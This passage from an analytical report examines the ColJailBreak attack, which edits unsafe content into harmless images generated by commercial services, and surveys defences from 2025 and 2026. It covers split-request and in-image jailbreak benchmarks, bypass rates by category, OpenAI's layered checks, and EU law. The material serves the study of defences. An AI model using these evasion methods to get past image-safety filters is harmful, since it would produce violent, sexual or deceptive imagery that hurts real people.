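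The attack's success rate falls from 51% at SLD's weakest setting to 38% at its strongest, so the images become harder to edit or less likely to be flagged after editing. The harmless prompts still describe tense scenes, and strong steering may change the people, poses or objects that the edit depends on. It may also make the surroundings less menacing, so that Q16 flags fewer images. The paper does not show which of these happened.

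Another irregularity is that the methods appear to have been tested on different sets of prompts in the row for self-harm on existing prompts. ColJailBreak's five rates there, such as 67.65% and 52.94%, fit a total of 34 prompts, while the baselines' rates fit the 11 prompts in the earlier table.

The ESD results also give some evidence of how much the commercial service contributes to the attack, a question the researchers did not ask. Their ESD model was built on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open-weight model from 2022. With its pictures as base images, ColJailBreak succeeded on 61 of the 100 UnsafeEdit prompts, compared with 61 for DALL·E 2's pictures and 66 for GPT-4's. On the existing prompts, excluding the irregular self-harm row, it succeeded on 68 of 94 with the ESD model's pictures, 61 with GPT-4's and 57 with DALL·E 2's.

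By the paper's main measure, an attacker gained almost nothing by using a commercial generator, so ColJailBreak's success rates cannot show what the attack gets from the company whose filter it is supposed to defeat. The generator may still have helped, because Q16 and NudeNet do not measure picture quality and the team reports no CLIP scores for these tests. When Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had people check quality and content together, DALL-E 3's pictures made a large difference.

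### Changing the editor and the source of the base image

Two further experiments, called ablations, replaced one part of the method at a time. The first compared ColJailBreak's inpainting model with three alternatives, using the same masks. Two of the alternatives were text-guided tools based on Stable Diffusion, and the third copied its new object from a reference picture. ColJailBreak's model had the highest ASR and CLIP score. Success therefore depends partly on the quality of the editing model, which suggests that the published rates would rise with better editors.

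The second experiment changed the source of the base image. In one variant, the researchers searched the web with the harmless prompt and picked the closest pictures by hand. In the other, they chose a substitute word themselves and used the commercial model to generate the scene. Both variants did clearly worse than the full method, which uses a pool of ten substitutes and automatic selection.

Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that both the pool and the selection matter, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. The full method had ten candidates, while the hand-picked word was apparently the only one tried. Choosing at random from the pool would have isolated the value of selection, and giving the human-chosen words ten attempts would have isolated the value of ChatGPT's suggestions.

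The web search is the closest the paper comes to a deliberate test without a commercial generator. Its poor result is unsurprising because a search engine rarely has a picture with the right people, setting and object. An attacker without access to DALL·E would be more likely to generate the base image with an open model, as in the ESD tests, or to have the open model draw the entire unsafe picture in one step. The paper includes no test of the one-step approach, so its results don't show whether the two-step procedure works better than using the unfiltered model the attacker already has.

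No independent group appears to have published a replication. The DALL·E 2 experiments can no longer be repeated exactly because OpenAI has shut that model down, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default image generator with a different model in 2025 (*Introducing 4o Image Generation*). The missing controls mostly do not depend on either service. Anyone with the prompts could still run Q16 on unedited base images, have people grade the results, or compare the attack with a single open model used alone.

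## Where an unsafe edit can be stopped, 2025 and 2026

In the ColJailBreak paper, Ma and colleagues tested existing defences and called for better ones, but proposed none. A defence could act at four points: the prompt, the base image, the edit and the publication of the result.

### The prompt and the base image

The prompt describes a harmless scene, so it gives a filter little evidence of an attack. Filters have become better at interpreting prompts since 2024. OpenAI now uses language models to check each request against its policies, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Such a check may detect the frightened bystander left over from the original prompt, but most odd scenes are innocent.

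A provider could also look at an account's whole history. ColJailBreak's question to ChatGPT about substitutes and its ten nearly identical scenes are more suspicious together than separately. OpenAI already reviews conversations for signs of biological misuse and sometimes suspends accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). If an attacker gets the substitutes elsewhere, the history contains only the ten scenes, which look like an illustrator trying out variations.

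The base image passes the output filter for the same reason the prompt passes the text filter. The service could instead make the image hard to edit by adding a protective perturbation, a change to the pixels that is too small to see and is meant to disrupt a diffusion model's attempt to alter the image. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites several such methods, including DiffusionGuard, but does not test any.

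These methods suit someone who wants to protect their own photographs. In ColJailBreak the image comes from the service, so the service would have to perturb every image it produces, which would also spoil its customers' legitimate edits. The service can't change the protection after the file leaves it, while the attacker can process the file, choose among editors and retry as often as they like. Perturbing commercial images also does nothing if the attacker generates the base image with an open model.

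### Generating and editing in one product

In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, its main language model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the generator could take images as input and transform them, so a user could create a picture and revise it in the same conversation. DALL·E 2 had offered more limited editing in 2022. Editing has since become a main selling point. When OpenAI released its latest image model on November 4, 2026, it promised more precise edits and said that people were creating 4 billion images a week with its products (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026).

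When the edit happens inside the service, the provider has the original picture, the instruction and the result, so its filters can check them together. For Images 2.5, the predecessor of the November model, OpenAI describes checks on the prompt, any uploaded image, the two combined (to detect malicious edits), and the finished picture.

OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 gives the most detailed measurements of how the layers work together. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce forbidden content, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of those (87.3%), and the prompt check caught 529 (77.2%). At least one of the two caught 658 (96.1%), leaving 27 undetected.

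The model also has a thinking mode, in which it reasons before drawing. In that mode it more often turned a hostile request into an acceptable picture, and 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22% in standard mode. The checks caught 87.5% of the rule-breaking images, a smaller share than in standard mode.

OpenAI reports that 1.09% of hostile prompts to one version of Images 2.5, and 1.41% to the other, led to an unsafe picture that its checks would have let through, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test. None of these differences was statistically significant. The system mostly blocked attempts to produce sexual content (89.1% with the first version), while for violence it usually produced a safe picture instead (83.1%).

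OpenAI chose the prompts and the policy for these tests, and an automated grader applied the labels. The card has no separate figure for edits. The closest is a mixed category that includes image-based requests, jailbreak attempts and pictures of religious figures, which had unsafe rates of 1.64% and 1.53%.

### How the checks hold up against outside attacks

Academic researchers have found much higher failure rates. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported an early test in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*. Their attack splits a forbidden request into a series of edits that each look harmless. They turned 150 requests that four chatbots had refused into 1,070 such series. Human raters found that the attack produced harmful content in 62.3% of cases on GPT-4o, 54.8% on GPT-4V, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

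Most of these requests were for pictures of text, such as an offensive slogan, and only 19.3% involved images alone. When the edits changed image content instead of text, success rates ranged from 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 72% on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to safeguards that check the latest message instead of the whole conversation, and that check the request more than the resulting picture.

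Newer editors accept instructions drawn or written on a picture, which creates another gap. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces IESBench, a set of 1,054 images in 15 risk categories, to test attacks that put the harmful request in the image. SI2ESBench, by Ye and colleagues, has 766 cases that split a request between text and images so that neither part is complete on its own. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models did not refuse, regardless of the picture they produced. The IESBench figures come from a 20% sample.

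| Model | Benchmark | Request in text | Request in the image | Request split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | IESBench | 46.8% | 71.7% | not tested |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | IESBench | 48.8% | 84.4% | not tested |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | SI2ESBench | 18.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | SI2ESBench | 40.4% | 65.9% | 76.1% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | SI2ESBench | 55.5% | 80.6% | 92.2% |
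| Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro (Alibaba) | SI2ESBench | 48.2% | 74.6% | 91.4% |

Hou and colleagues write that the leading commercial models can reject most harmful requests made in text, though on their sample the models rejected just over half. When the request was in the picture instead, 70.3% of the full set of 1,054 images got past GPT Image 1.5 and 80.9% got past Nano Banana Pro.

An image model can accept an unsafe request without producing a harmful picture. When Ye and colleagues removed the visual half of their split requests, GPT Image 2 accepted 95.8% of them, but only 8.5% led to a clearly harmful edit, compared with 62.1% when both halves were present. A language model made these judgements, and on a sample of 350 pictures its overall rate was within a percentage point of the human raters'.

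GPT Image 2 is the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, for which OpenAI reported that about 99% of hostile prompts ended safely. Much of the discrepancy comes from the attack itself, since even on SI2ESBench the model stopped 82% of requests made in plain text. The choice of categories matters as well. These are the results for split requests, with counts reconstructed from the published percentages:

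| Category | Requests that got past GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|
| Hate and extremism | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| Child abuse | 3 of 43 (7%) |
| Physical violence | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Self-harm | 34 of 76 (45%) |
| Animal abuse | 31 of 52 (60%) |
| Visual misinformation | 158 of 192 (82%) |
| Disgusting or frightening imagery | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Medical misinformation | 83 of 84 (99%) |
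| Record tampering | 108 of 108 (100%) |

The last four categories make up 63% of the benchmark and account for 441 of the 523 requests that got through. In the other six categories, 29% of requests got through. A forged certificate looks like any other certificate, so an output filter often has nothing visible to catch, and some of these edits may not violate OpenAI's rules. In most of ColJailBreak's categories, the unsafe content is visible in the image. If a ColJailBreak attacker used GPT Image 2 for the edit, the request would also be in plain text, which is the easiest form to stop.

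### Having the model judge the edit first

Each of the three groups proposed a defence that makes the model work out what the user wants before it draws anything. Wang and colleagues' defence, Think-Twice, adds an instruction telling the model to describe the picture it is about to make and decide whether it is safe. They tested it on 40 sequences that had succeeded against all four chatbots. Describing the picture alone stopped 0 to 55% of the attacks, depending on the chatbot. Asking for a safety decision alone stopped 90 to 98%, and combining the two stopped 93 to 100%.

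The researchers could not access the chatbots' system prompts, the provider's standing instructions, so they added the instruction to the user's message. An attacker would leave it out, so the provider would have to build it in. All 40 cases were attacks, so the test could not show how many harmless edits the instruction would block.

Some new open image editors, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, use a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to interpret the picture and the instruction. Hou and colleagues' defence uses that same model to judge whether the edited image would be safe, appropriate and legal before the editor starts generating it. This check adds little time because the model has already processed the inputs and can reuse that work. The defence is meant to turn a visual request back into language, where models have had more safety training.

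The defence cut the share of IESBench attacks that succeeded against a locally run Qwen editor from 100% to 66.9%. Hou and colleagues describe this as comparable to the leading commercial systems, and the rate for GPT Image 1.5 was 70.3%. With the defence, the rate ranged from 8% to 100% across categories. The researchers say the defence is weaker against fabricated or misleading information because spotting it takes up-to-date knowledge. In a smaller test that mixed harmful and harmless requests, the model recognised 75% of attacks when it reasoned in writing and about half when it did not.

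Ye and colleagues extended this approach so that the model has to reconstruct the whole edit. They write an edit as

η = (r, a, s)

where *r* is the thing in the picture to change, *a* is the action and *s* is whatever else the action needs, such as the new object. The model fills in all three from the text and the images together, predicts the result and decides whether to allow it. Inserting a harmful object into a harmless scene is exactly the kind of change that this format makes explicit.

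Of the 766 split requests, extracting any written words from the images and running a text classifier on them rejected only 4.1%, because the images conveyed the request through pictures. Hou and colleagues' method rejected 68.4%. Asking for a free-form description of the intended edit raised this to 86.3%, and asking for the three parts separately raised it to 93.1%. This last version reduced the share of requests that got through an open Qwen editor from 100% to 6.9% and took about four seconds per request.

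That result looks much weaker next to the tests on harmless edits. Ye and colleagues made 100 of these using the same source pictures and the same split format, and tried both methods under a strict and a relaxed safety rule:

| Method | Rule | Harmful edits rejected | Harmless edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' method | Strict | 68.4% | 44% |
| Three-part reconstruction | Strict | 93.1% | 11% |
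| Hou and colleagues' method | Relaxed | 48.7% | 55% |
| Three-part reconstruction | Relaxed | 66.8% | 60% |

Under the strict rule, the model had to refuse anything it could not confidently call safe, and could not assume that the user had permission. Three-part reconstruction then rejected 93% of the harmful edits and 89% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Under the relaxed rule, the gap between the two rates widened to 27 percentage points, but 40% of the harmless edits were still rejected, and a commercial editor with that rate would soon lose customers. Ordinary plain-text edits may be rejected less often, since the harmless edits in this test closely resembled the attacks.

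### Editors that refuse nothing

None of this stops an attacker who runs the editor on their own computer. Both benchmarks included open-weight models in their normal state, among them Qwen-Image-Edit, ByteDance's BAGEL and versions of FLUX.2 from the German company Black Forest Labs, and none refused any requests. The defences are optional extra steps, like Safe Latent Diffusion's correction, so the attacker can leave them out. They could still help on websites that host open models for people without the hardware or skill to run their own.

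Blocking the attack at the commercial service achieves very little if open models can produce an equally good base image. In ColJailBreak's tests, base images from a 2022 open model with concept removal led to almost the same success rates as images from the commercial services. Current open models are far better than that one. Ye and colleagues generated 659 of their 766 source images with Z-Image-Turbo, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and then inspected every picture by hand. This process is close to ColJailBreak's first step, but without a commercial service.

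For the second step, both benchmarks recorded how often an editor carried out the requested change. On IESBench, the open Qwen editor did so in 92.9% of cases and FLUX.2 [dev] in 87.1%. Dividing the leading commercial models' valid edits by the requests they accepted gives about 90% for GPT Image 1.5 and 98% for Nano Banana Pro. The best open editor was therefore on a par with GPT Image 1.5.

SI2ESBench is harder because the editor has to combine information from several images, and the open models were further behind on it. The best of them, FLUX.2 [klein], made the requested change 81% of the time, compared with 94% of accepted requests for GPT Image 2 and 96% for Nano Banana Pro. The other two open models did so about 60% of the time. The gap between FLUX.2 [klein] and GPT Image 2 is similar in the four categories where GPT Image 2 accepted most requests, so the mix of accepted requests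 does not explain it.

These figures measure whether an edit worked, not image quality or how well a model can compose a difficult scene from scratch. Skill at composing such scenes gave DALL-E 3 its advantage in the experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. Repeating their comparison with 2026 models would show how much of that advantage remains. Existing evidence suggests it has shrunk considerably for simple scenes like those ColJailBreak used.

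### Provenance marks and the law

Once the edited picture exists, the remaining measures can help people recognise it, limit its spread or punish those responsible. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, to its images. In Images 2.5, it also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI says the watermark is meant to make provenance more resilient, and acknowledges that no single solution is enough.

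In ColJailBreak, both the metadata and the watermark would be on the base image before the attacker edits it. An editing program can easily drop the metadata when it saves the new file. The watermark may survive in the unedited parts of the picture, though OpenAI reports no test of this. If it does, a viewer can use it to identify the picture as artificial, which matters for a fake photograph of a politician but much less for gore or harassment. The watermark could also mislead, because it would link OpenAI to a picture whose offensive part came from another model.

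European Union law now requires marking. From December 2, 2026, providers whose generative systems were on the EU market before August 2 must mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty falls on the provider, and an attacker with a downloaded model has a strong incentive to disable the marking.

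An EU ban on "nudification" apps took effect the same day. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) describes it as prohibiting AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. The text Jarovsky quotes covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. For adults, it applies to realistic material showing an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

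This law covers only some of the images ColJailBreak can produce. It does not ban images of violence, harassment or self-harm, or sexual images of adults who do not exist. For the images it does ban, the law applies to the editing stage, which the commercial image service cannot control. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against creating the banned material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. What counts as adequate is less clear for an open-weight editor, because users can delete its safeguards.

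Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has barely begun. On December 3, the day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Regulators can find public websites, but someone running an editor on their own computer may go unnoticed until they share the picture.
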